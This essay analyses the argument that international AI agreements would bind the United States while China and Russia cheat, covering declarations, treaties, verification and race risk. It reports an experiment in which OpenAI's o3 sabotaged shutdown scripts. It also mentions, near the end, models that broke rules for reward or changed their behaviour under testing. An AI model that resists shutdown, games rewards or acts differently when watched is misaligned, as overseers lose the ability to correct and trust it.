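# The argument that international AI agreements constrain the United States while its rivals ignore them

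## What international AI rules exist and what they require of the United States

International AI agreements set out how governments will develop, use or oversee artificial intelligence. Since 2023, governments have issued several summit declarations, drawn up a human rights convention and the founding agreement of a Chinese-led organisation in Shanghai, and set up a scientific panel and a discussion forum at the United Nations. Stronger proposals would have states cap or slow the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Many American officials and analysts oppose such limits on the grounds that the United States would obey them while its rivals, above all China and Russia, would cheat or stay out (the one-sided constraint argument).

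Any limit on frontier AI would at first constrain the United States most, whoever else signed it, because the United States has most of the hardware for training and running AI models. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations estimate that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has roughly 15%. All other countries, including Russia, share the remaining 10% or so.

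### Treaties, pledges and foreign laws

A binding agreement, such as a treaty, creates legal duties for the states that ratify it. A political commitment is a declaration or pledge that states endorse without legal obligation, so a government that ignores one may harm its reputation but breaks no law. Press reports often confuse the two. The headline of Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It*, for instance, referred to an "International Treaty on AI" that the United States had refused to join. The text, from the Paris AI summit of February 2025, was a political commitment with no means of enforcement.

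Even a treaty does not bind a state that has only signed it. Signing signals support for the treaty's aims, and the state becomes a party when it later ratifies. In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty before the president can ratify it. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains that under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. Most treaties also require a minimum number of ratifications before their main duties apply to any state.

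Outside any treaty, American companies can also face the laws that other jurisdictions pass for their own markets, mainly the European Union's AI Act of 2024. In a declaration reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the EU describes the Act as its means of regulating private actors that place AI systems on the European market, or make them available or use them there. An American developer with European customers therefore has to meet the Act's requirements, although the United States never agreed to them.

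Unlike a treaty, the EU AI Act places no duty on the American government, and a company can avoid it by keeping a product out of Europe. Chinese companies that sell there are subject to the same law. The EU can also change the rules on its own. Tanner and colleagues report that in 2026 it delayed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems by 16 months but let the transparency rules take effect on 2 August. A code of practice explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet the Act's obligations on transparency, safety and security. Most major AI companies have agreed to follow it, according to the London think tank Chatham House, whose analysts call the code highly contested, non-binding and open to geopolitical pressure.

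The Act does impose real costs on American companies, especially those that build a single version of a model for every market and design it to meet European requirements. But the EU can impose those costs because the companies want to sell to its customers. The Act would still apply if the United States refused every AI treaty on offer, so it is weak evidence for or against joining one.

### The summit declarations

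The table shows the three powers' positions in the main civilian frameworks as of late 2026. Military declarations and the talks on autonomous weapons have proceeded separately.

| Framework | Legal force | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Political commitment | Endorsed | Endorsed | Absent |
| Seoul Declaration (2024) | Political commitment | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
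| Paris statement (2025) | Political commitment | Refused | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | Political commitment | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Treaty, not in force | Signed, not ratified | Not a signatory | Not a signatory |
| UN scientific panel (2025) | Advisory body | Voted against appointing its members | Supportive | Nominated an expert |
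| World AI Cooperation Organization (2026) | Treaty, binding on states that ratify | Not a founding signatory | Ratified | Signed |

The series of summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. Participants including the United States and China acknowledged that frontier AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, and agreed to work together to understand the risks. In Seoul in May 2024, a smaller group endorsed a declaration on safe, innovative and inclusive AI, and companies made voluntary safety pledges. In Paris in 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign a statement that China, India and the EU accepted.

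The United States returned a year later and endorsed the declaration that the AI Impact Summit (2026) adopted in New Delhi. The declaration lists 87 countries as endorsers, including China and Russia, plus the EU and the UN's agricultural development fund. Other counts differ slightly, probably because some governments endorsed late. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives 88 countries and organisations, and New India Samachar's *The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026) gives 91.

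The three powers agreed to very little. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in a text of a few pages. The endorsers "take note" of a charter on wider access to AI, a network of scientific institutions and guidelines on retraining workers. On security, they recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The declaration has no provisions on how powerful a model may become, how much compute a developer may use or what tests a model must pass before release. By then the summits had also shifted their focus from the hazards of AI to spreading its benefits, as *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) observed.

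So none of the three powers could easily break the one recent summit text they all endorsed. Washington also uses non-binding texts for its own projects. Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, rests on such a declaration, which 24 signatories had joined by the summer of 2026. Earlier administrations, including the first Trump administration, endorsed several voluntary texts, among them the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development in 2019. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the refusals of 2025 as a break with that practice.

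### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024, and the United States signed that day. Unlike earlier, non-binding texts, the convention imposes legal obligations on states that ratify it, according to the research project ENSURED. Those states must ensure that the development and use of AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

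The convention is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. American ratification looks unlikely. *The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention*, from the London barristers' chambers Doughty Street Chambers, warned that the United States might never ratify because any administration has difficulty getting a treaty approved.

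The convention's membership comes closer than that of any other AI instrument to what the one-sided constraint argument describes. It is a treaty that the United States has signed and China and Russia have not. If it took effect and the Senate approved it, the United States would have legal duties that its two main rivals did not.

The convention sets principles for the use of AI but does not limit capability or compute, and it exempts activities that protect national security. Each party can also choose how to apply the principles to private companies, which build nearly all American frontier models. Norway has declared that it will apply them to private actors in full. Ukraine has declared that it will take "other appropriate measures" instead, and the United States could follow Ukraine. No one would be able to punish a breach. According to Portfolio, a conference of the parties would interpret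 the convention and monitor its implementation but could not act as a court or impose sanctions. Portfolio also reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a treaty but for now mainly serves to let governments show where they stand.

### The United Nations panel and Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies by consensus, meaning that no state, including the United States, forced a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who assess the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks in an annual report. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of all member states.

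American policy hardened soon afterwards. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the American representative asked for a recorded vote and objected that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate. *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), the UN's summary of the meeting, lists 117 votes in favour and 2 against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. China's representative urged the panel to prioritise helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity. Russia had nominated one of the experts, which annoyed Ukraine.

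Losing that vote placed no legal obligations on the United States. The panel can publish findings, but it has no authority to tell governments or companies what to do. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to make policy recommendations in their first report, arguing that these would politicise the evidence. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States took part at working level, with a White House adviser who spoke about adoption and economic growth. A second session will take place in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet provided for any after that.

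### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed the founding treaty in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The United States did not sign. Others joined later, and in November the Chinese foreign ministry spoke of 38 founding members, as Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) reported. China became the first country to ratify the treaty when its legislature approved ratification on 6 November.

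The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force, according to a commentary on its text by the law professor Konstantinos Magliveras (2026). The organisation's council is to decide by consensus where possible and otherwise by two thirds of the members present and voting. At minimum attendance, fewer than half of the original 29 signatories could pass a decision.

Such a decision would probably not restrain anyone's AI development, since the organisation has other purposes. Chinese state television described three lines of work in CCTV News' *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026): providing training and technology to developing countries, matching countries' needs with what others can supply, and supporting the UN's role in AI governance. According to the same report, membership will bring no "unnecessary" restrictions on a country's own AI development, which leaves some room for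 necessary ones, though nobody has said what they might be. For now, the agreement requires China to host and support a cooperation body, but it does not limit which models Chinese developers can train.

No binding AI agreement has both the United States and China as parties. The United States has signed a European convention that China has not joined, and China has ratified an agreement that the United States did not sign.

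### Present limits and proposed ones

None of these civilian frameworks limits American AI development today. General treaties on trade, human rights or the conduct of war apply to AI as they do to other technologies, but none stops an American company from training a larger model or releasing it sooner. The strongest foreign rules are the EU's, and those are conditions for selling in Europe. Chatham House's analysts see little prospect of change soon because they judge enforceable agreements politically untenable for both Washington and Beijing at present.

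The dispute is therefore about agreements that do not exist yet. Suppose the United States and China each promised not to train any model with more than a fixed amount of compute. Compliance would mean keeping to that limit in each country's company and military data centres. Defection would mean breaking or abandoning the deal while the other side kept to it. A state could defect openly, by announcing that it was leaving, or secretly, by training a larger model at a hidden site. Verification would mean using inspections, measurements and intelligence to check whether the other side was complying.

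These ideas barely apply to the texts now in place. A government can hardly cheat on a declaration's request to take note of a charter, and it would gain no lead over a rival by doing so. The Chinese, Russian and American signatures at New Delhi are therefore little evidence of how any of the three countries would behave under a cap on compute.

Opponents of international rules can reply, with some justification, that texts imposing few duties now can lead to stricter rules later. A conference of the parties to the European convention could, over the years, develop shared expectations of what the convention requires, and UN reports can provide the basis for later rules. But each step towards a legal duty would need new consent from the United States, given either by the Senate or by a president through an executive agreement. A General Assembly majority cannot impose limits on American AI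 models. The one-sided constraint argument is therefore a warning about an agreement the United States might choose to join, and its strength depends on the agreement's terms and how the other parties would behave after signing.

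## The case that AI treaties would bind only the United States

Four texts set out the one-sided constraint argument at length. The earliest, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, is a chapter in the March 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), which Congress created to work out how the United States could keep its technological lead. The chapter opposes a global ban on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action.

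The other three texts deal with AI in general. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue against any binding limit on American AI. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, published *AI Dialogue with China* a week before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026. That paper accepts talks but not signed commitments. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, want the United States to keep AI from China altogether. Thierer works at R Street, so two of the four texts have ties to the same think tank, and their closing warnings are almost identical.

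### The five premises

None of the four lays the argument out step by step, but together they supply five premises:

- The United States would obey the agreement.
- Its rivals would not.
- The United States could not see them cheating.
- The cheater would gain a great deal.
- Being cheated would be worse for the United States than racing without an agreement.

The table shows how much support each text offers. "Argued" means the text gives reasons or evidence, good or bad, and "asserted" means it only states or assumes the point.

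| Premise | NSCAI | McBride and Thierer | R Street Institute | Dodge and Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States would obey | Argued | Asserted | Asserted | Argued |
| Rivals would not | Argued | Mostly asserted | Argued from past treaties | Argued |
| Cheating would stay hidden | Argued, for weapons | Argued | Argued briefly | Argued |
| The cheater would gain much | Asserted | Asserted | Argued from past treaties | Argued in part |
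| Being cheated is worse than racing | Asserted | Argued in part | Asserted | Asserted |

Some simple arithmetic shows how the premises work together. Give an unrestrained race a value of zero. Let G be what the United States gains if both sides keep the agreement, L what it loses if the rival cheats undetected, and p the probability that this happens. Signing then has an expected value of (1 − p)G − pL, which is positive only when p is below G/(G + L). If the loss would be nine times the gain, the United States should sign only if it puts the chance of undetected cheating below 10%. If loss and gain are equal, anything below 50% will do. (This assumes that the United States could answer any cheating it did detect at no cost, which is generous to the treaty.)

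Dishonest rivals and weak inspections raise p, and a large advantage from cheating raises L. The sceptics write mostly about p and much less about L. Only McBride and Thierer say much about G.

### Would the United States obey?

Dodge and Hochberg base this premise on domestic law. They argue that the rule of law backs treaties in the United States and allied countries, so people there obey the resulting rules "more or less". They add that during the Cold War, American institutions ruled out any cheating on an arms agreement while it was in force.

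This is probably the strongest of the five premises, and it fits frontier AI well. Private companies build the leading American models. A company that secretly broke a legal cap on training would need many engineers, suppliers and lawyers to stay silent, and any of them could go to a court or a newspaper.

The NSCAI points instead to the Pentagon's procedures. Lawyers review every new weapon and advise commanders in the field. A 2012 directive requires senior officials to approve an autonomous lethal weapon before development begins and again before the armed forces receive it. These procedures show that the American military takes the laws of war seriously, which is related to but different from keeping an arms treaty.

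Oddly, McBride and Thierer weaken the premise that AI treaties would bind only the United States. They write that nations "cheat and fail to live up to their legal commitments" when their security or prosperity is under threat. If that holds for nations in general, it holds for the United States too, and a treaty that no country keeps would be useless but not one-sided.

Arms treaties usually let a party withdraw after giving notice, so the United States could also lawfully leave an AI agreement once it suspected a rival of cheating. The R Street Institute responds that when Japan left the naval treaties of the 1930s, the other signatories had already spent years planning their fleets around the limits. Under an AI agreement, American companies would similarly have left data centres unbuilt, and building them would take years.

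### Would its rivals cheat?

A rival can frustrate an agreement by refusing to join or by joining and then breaking it, and sceptics often treat these as the same problem. McBride and Thierer say that AI safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations". Their main evidence is that China declined to endorse a non-binding blueprint on responsible military AI, which shows that China may refuse to join. That is much easier to guard against than a state that signs and then cheats, because the United States can make its own duties depend on Chinese ratification.

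Dodge and Hochberg address that harder case, writing that "Beijing intends to cheat". They cite China's record under trade agreements, where they say it took the benefits and used state power to block enforcement, as well as German and Soviet violations of earlier arms treaties. They also cite a hacking campaign that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding tool to carry out 80 to 90% of an espionage operation against about 30 targets, and roughly four of the intrusions succeeded. Less than four months before the disclosure, China's premier had proposed a plan for global AI governance.

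The hacking shows that Chinese agencies will use American AI against American interests. But it broke no AI agreement, because none covered it, and governments that keep their arms treaties also spy on one another. I put more weight on Dodge and Hochberg's point that in a state without the rule of law, politics takes precedence over legal restrictions.

 Compliance there depends on what the leadership wants at the time, since no independent court can hold it to a promise.

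Chinese compliance is conditional, but that doesn't make cheating certain. Dodge and Hochberg themselves expect China to join an AI agreement only if its leaders believe it gives them a comparative advantage. A government that believed this would have a reason to preserve the agreement, at least until it expected to gain more by breaking it.

The NSCAI was more cautious, writing that commitments from states such as Russia or China "likely would be empty ones". It noted that neither country had published anything like the Pentagon's 2012 directive. Russia had sent poorly performing unmanned ground vehicles into combat in Syria, and a Chinese manufacturer was advertising an armed drone, the Blowfish A3, as capable of autonomous lethal strikes. These examples are evidence of lower standards for new weapons, but they reveal little about whether either country would keep its commitments, because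 no agreement prohibited either system.

### Could cheating stay hidden?

The commission's case is strongest here. Two drones can look identical and differ only in whether their software waits for an operator's approval before firing. To check the software, foreign inspectors would need access to the code at short notice, and a state that granted this would risk showing an enemy how to defeat its weapons. Governments had also not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons for inspectors to apply, despite discussing the weapons at the United Nations since 2014.

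McBride and Thierer apply similar reasoning to AI models. They argue that inspectors can monitor nuclear weapons because the components are scarce, expensive or hard to move. Training a leading AI model also takes enormous resources, but they expect that to change quickly. Inspectors would then need deep access to models, datasets and proprietary code. McBride and Thierer think states are very unlikely to allow this, because companies had refused early access even to the first government AI safety institutes.

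The R Street Institute adds that there is no AI equivalent of naval tonnage. Counting a model's parameters, the numerical values that it learns in training, is a poor guide to what it can do, and a research programme that complies with a treaty looks the same as one that violates it. Dodge and Hochberg give the example of a single model that writes a legal brief in the morning, drafts a phishing campaign at noon and helps to design proteins in the evening, with no change that an inspector could see. (According to their closing note, Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section that contains this passage, and the authors edited it.)

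All this is a strong argument against an agreement on how states use AI or what their models can do, but a weaker one against a cap on training compute. Inspectors would verify such a cap by checking chips, buildings and power supplies, which are physical and, for the largest models, hard to hide.

Dodge and Hochberg also reject ceilings on computing time, but their reasoning conflicts with their own policy. They want the United States to stop advanced chips from reaching China, and they call hardware the most visible point at which it can do so. They then cite chip smuggling as proof that no one could enforce a treaty. If smuggling on that scale would ruin a treaty, it would also seriously damage export controls. One difference does favour the sceptics, which is that export controls follow goods as they leave friendly countries, whereas a treaty would require inspectors to count what is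 already inside China.

### How much would a cheater gain?

The argument holds only if a secret advance in AI would bring a large advantage. Most of the sceptics take this for granted. McBride and Thierer say that countries in control of AI will gain significant strategic advantages. The R Street Institute says that a party which defects gains "a distinct edge", and that Japan and the Soviet Union did so under earlier treaties.

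Dodge and Hochberg offer the only concrete evidence from AI itself. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws across every major operating system and browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. For cyberattack, at least, a single generation of models can give a large advantage. A government that secretly had such a model while its rivals kept to a cap could break into their computers on a large scale.

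A country that cheated might not stay ahead for long if others can catch up cheaply. Dodge and Hochberg also describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that could compete with the best American systems on many tasks, reportedly after spending less than $6 million on training. With only a short lead, the cheating country would have to use it quickly, which might expose the cheating.

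### Would being cheated be worse than racing?

The argument depends on the claim that an agreement would be worse than having none, and sceptics defend this claim least. The NSCAI says that the problems of a ban on autonomous weapons outweigh its potential benefits, but its chapter estimates neither. The commission also warns that unchecked use of these weapons around the world could lead to unintended escalation, which is a risk of having no agreement.

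McBride and Thierer come closest to making an argument. They consider fears about AI's effect on democracy overblown and think AI is unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats. If they are right, G, the gain from mutual restraint, is close to zero. Almost any chance of cheating is then too much, and even a perfectly verified treaty would hardly be worth having. Their conclusion therefore depends more on their view of AI's dangers than on anything about China.

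Dodge and Hochberg cannot take this route, because they think the dangers are real. They describe an experiment in which the research group Palisade tested whether AI models would let someone shut them down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when it was not instructed to allow shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it was. Dodge and Hochberg say that such systems are developing, in lay terms, "a mind of their own". They nevertheless conclude that the United States must go as fast as possible, without weighing that speed against the behaviour they describe or considering race risk, the added chance of accident, war or loss of control that comes from hurrying.

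### Why a freeze would help the country behind

The sceptics also argue that China would gain from a treaty even if every party were honest. Dodge and Hochberg argue that China favours arms control partly because it trails the United States in AI models and in the hardware to run them, so it benefits when everyone else slows down.

Suppose that American developers are eight months ahead of Chinese developers, and both countries agree to train nothing more capable than today's best American model. The American developers have to stop advancing at once, while the Chinese developers can continue for another eight months, until they catch up. The treaty therefore erases the American lead even if inspectors confirm that both countries complied.

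This claim is correct for a freeze at a fixed level, but other kinds of limit would work differently. If an agreement let each country at most double its compute every year, the American lead of about five to one in AI supercomputing would be the same a decade later. Even under a freeze, the country with more chips could run more copies of its models and put them to more uses.

Chinese developers might also find it harder to catch up. Dodge and Hochberg believe that DeepSeek almost certainly trained its model on the outputs of Western models. To the extent that Chinese companies advance by copying, a halt to American progress would leave them with nothing better to copy. They could still reach the level where American models stopped, but anyone who violated the agreement to go further would have to do more of the work alone.

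### Can enemies agree at all?

Dodge and Hochberg's argument builds on the work of the strategist Colin Gray, including *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992). Gray argued that states build weapons because their political aims conflict, so a treaty that limits the weapons without resolving the conflict treats only a symptom. He considered arms control paradoxical because hostile states, which need limits, cannot agree on them, while friendly states could easily agree but have no need to.

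Dodge and Hochberg think AI makes matters worse. The United States and China want different world orders, and AI gives each more power to create the one it wants. Military AI also relies on the same technology as commercial AI, so a government that gave up military AI would have to give up some commercial AI too.

The best-known answer predates Gray's book by three decades. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, limit the damage if war came and reduce the cost of preparing for it. On this view, arms control is normally between hostile governments. Two governments that distrust each other can still both want to avoid a war that starts from a false alarm, and either may keep a bargain purely out of self-interest.

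Gray's position is more persuasive where an agreement would change the balance of power, as a freeze on frontier AI probably would, because one side's gain is then the other's loss. Schelling and Halperin's is more persuasive where both sides fear the same accident. Which position fits AI therefore depends largely on whether AI is mainly a source of power or a shared hazard. Gray's thesis doesn't cover that question, since it concerns what states do once they see a technology as a source of power.

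Most of the sceptics don't fully agree with Gray. The R Street Institute praises the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, an example of the kind of cooperation between potential enemies that Schelling and Halperin had in mind. Only Dodge and Hochberg treat agreement with China as hopeless in principle.

### The objection from sovereignty

The Trump administration's official statements usually make a different case. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, addressed the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025. According to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*, he rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" and denied that "bureaucratic management" was a path to prosperity. A sympathetic commentary, the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios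 On AI*, took him to mean that the UN would not dictate American AI policy.

Kratsios repeated the position in New Delhi in February 2026, at the summit where the United States endorsed a voluntary declaration. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he said that AI governance "must be local" because it has to serve the needs of particular people. He described international efforts as either purely symbolic or "a sacrifice of national self-determination", and said that a focus on safety raised the danger that governments would use AI for "tyrannical control". He did not mention treaty violations by China or Russia.

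The fear that rivals would cheat is separate from the objection based on sovereignty. If inspections revealed every breach within a day, the one-sided constraint argument would be much weaker, but Kratsios would still object to an international body with authority over American AI. A treaty between Washington and Beijing that created no such body would address much of the sovereignty objection but would not reduce the fear of cheating.

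The two often appear together. McBride and Thierer worry about cheating, but also warn that foreign governments could press the United States to surrender free-speech protections in the name of safe AI. The administration does not reject arms control as such. In a 2025 statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the United States called UN efforts to control AI "counterproductive" but predicted that AI would increase confidence in arms control agreements.

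### Trump's warning about falling behind

Trump's objection is mainly about competition. In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development, he told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, accepted the need for some safety measures but did not want the United States to lose its edge.

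Trump returned to the subject in an interview that CBS broadcast on 8 November. Asked whether the country should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China, he called them manageable. He said he did not mind "guardrails" but refused regulations that would put the United States in "a deep second position", according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* quotes his reason: "If we don't have it, China's going to have it."

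China does regulate AI at home, and requires companies to register many public chatbots before release. If Trump were right that China had no restrictions, the United States would have a good reason not to restrain itself alone, but a weaker reason to refuse a mutual agreement, since China would have more to give up.

Eleven days after the broadcast, Trump combined arguments about competition and sovereignty in a speech at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that he promised to oppose anything that would "control and stifle" the technology. At the same talks, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

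Distrust of China does not strictly follow party lines. In May 2026, as the administration prepared for AI talks with Beijing, Semafor reported that the Republican senator James Lankford favoured a dialogue that might lead to "some kind of international agreement". The Democrat Richard Blumenthal doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and expected it to steal intellectual property.

### What the sceptics would do instead

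Dodge and Hochberg would deny rivals AI technology instead of making agreements with them. The United States and its allies control most of the world's advanced chips, the machines that make them and much of the expertise. Dodge and Hochberg want Washington to use this position to impose strict export controls on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and to press its allies to join in. The controls would cover hardware, software, designs, cloud access and the movement of skilled people, as well as chips already in circulation. Meanwhile, American companies would develop AI as fast as they could.

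Denial is attractive because it requires neither trust nor Beijing's signature, but it doesn't last. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the advantage in these supplies has a half-life of five to ten years, and they expect the longer figure only if governments enforce the controls much better than they do now. Denial also doesn't limit what American developers build, which matters to anyone who thinks the danger comes partly from them.

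American policy only partly follows Dodge and Hochberg's advice to deny China chips "as broadly as possible". On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. In the same week, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), Trump floated the idea of letting Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to Chinese buyers once newer designs have overtaken them, perhaps in two or three years.

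Instead of a signed agreement, the R Street Institute supports continuous dialogue, voluntary norms and channels for managing a crisis, none of which would slow American developers. It worries that officials who want a success to announce will let talks drift into binding commitments. It also complains that Beijing sent diplomats rather than engineers to talks under the Biden administration, and that the Trump administration has put the Treasury in charge. McBride and Thierer similarly call dialogue wise but formally binding constraints foolish.

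Recent diplomacy between the United States and China looks a lot like this. In 2024 Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026). In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for urgent communication about AI incidents. Two months later the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

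### The promises that the 2021 commission supported

The NSCAI urged the United States to declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China to say the same. It recommended this despite distrusting Russian and Chinese commitments, as later sceptics also do. The commission admitted that nobody could verify such pledges. It also knew that Russia had reportedly once installed a system to automate nuclear launches, and that Chinese participants in unofficial talks had hesitated to make a similar pledge.

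The commission reasoned that a country confident that others were not automating their nuclear launches would have less incentive to automate its own. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. The commission mislabeled it a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. An AI system that might start a nuclear war by mistake endangers its owner, so the premise that a cheater gains much is false here, and a promise can be useful without inspectors. Cheating is much more tempting under an agreement on frontier AI, where it could bring a secret lead.

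Arms control specialists contributed to these recommendations. Klare (2021) reports in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* that a group of them met representatives of the commission in November 2020. The specialists called for human control over every nuclear decision, talks with Russia and China about escalation, and automatic "tripwires" to stop military systems from escalating a conflict without human approval. All three proposals appeared in the final report in some form.

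The NSCAI also treated verification as a problem that research might solve. It asked the Departments of Defense and Energy to find ways for a state to show that an AI-enabled weapon works as intended without exposing its secrets. One idea was that weapons would keep tamper-resistant records of their operation, and foreign inspectors could spot-check these if they suspected a violation. Dodge and Hochberg hold that verification is impossible with AI, but the commission wrote that compliance could not be verified "at present", and it did not rule out regulating specific technologies once an agreement could be verified.

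## The case that a shared danger makes mutual limits worthwhile

Supporters of mutual limits think that an unrestrained AI race would endanger the United States even if it won, and that an agreement a rival might break could therefore still be the better choice. Sceptics of AI treaties compare the same two options but say little about how the race would go.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) considers a race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most mental work at least as well as the most capable people, and then superintelligence, which would far exceed them. It describes three dangers: a rival could overtake the United States, the race could provoke a war, or people could lose control of the AI. Earlier arms races carried the first two dangers, but the third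 is new. Loss of control matters most to the case for limits because it threatens the winner as much as the loser.

### Being overtaken

At most one country can win an AI race, and it might not be the United States. Taken alone, this risk is as good a reason to speed up as to negotiate, and sceptics such as Dodge and Hochberg use it to argue for speeding up. It supports limits only if American haste makes China race harder.

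Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a government that sees its rival racing may conclude that it must race too or be at the rival's mercy, and that talks are hopeless. A race can therefore start because each side expects one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think one had started by mid-2025, since governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and developers were releasing many leading models for anyone to download.

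In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still saw no clear sign that China was racing to superintelligence. They found no secrecy like that of the nuclear arms race, and no public talk from Beijing of getting there first. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of such an effort "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". But this evidence covers only public behaviour, which would not reveal a secret state programme. Chinese companies could also compete hard for commercial reasons, without any plan from Beijing.

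Winning the race may also bring less than racers hope. They usually expect a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to dominate every other country. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this probably requires a large lead, not just first place. For example, a country with AI at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29. Large leads are hard to keep when foreign spies can steal a finished model, and AI companies' defences generally rate two or three on a five-level security scale. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that a gap could open quickly if AI systems began to improve AI very fast, though they think this would also make loss of control more likely.

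### Provoking a war

Faster military AI would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis and might tempt them to hand nuclear launch decisions to software. Because AI capability is hard to measure, both sides could enter a confrontation expecting to win. Each might also fear that the other's AI would soon locate its submarines and mobile missile launchers. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the available countermeasures. Rendall and colleagues answer that the fear alone could make a government quicker to launch its missiles.

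They are more cautious about preventive war, in which one country attacks to stop another from getting ahead. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and neither the United States nor China would lightly bomb a nuclear-armed rival's data centres. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba in 1962, and much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which the two countries might fight over anyway.

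The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that speed might instead make the rivalry safer. She thinks the danger comes largely from the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments are most likely to miscalculate. Her argument is a reasonable answer to the fear of war by mistake but a poor one to loss of control, because a shorter wait leaves less time to make the systems safe. In the same collection, the policy researcher Miles Brundage warns that rapid development is already leading developers to cut corners.

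### Losing control

Engineers train an AI model by rewarding the behaviour they want rather than writing its goals line by line, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. A model that behaves well in training may therefore behave differently once people use it. Rendall and colleagues point to models that knowingly broke rules to get a reward, and to others that could often tell when they were being tested and sometimes changed their behaviour. Getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend is known as the alignment problem. If developers built a superintelligence without solving it, people might be unable to correct or stop the system.

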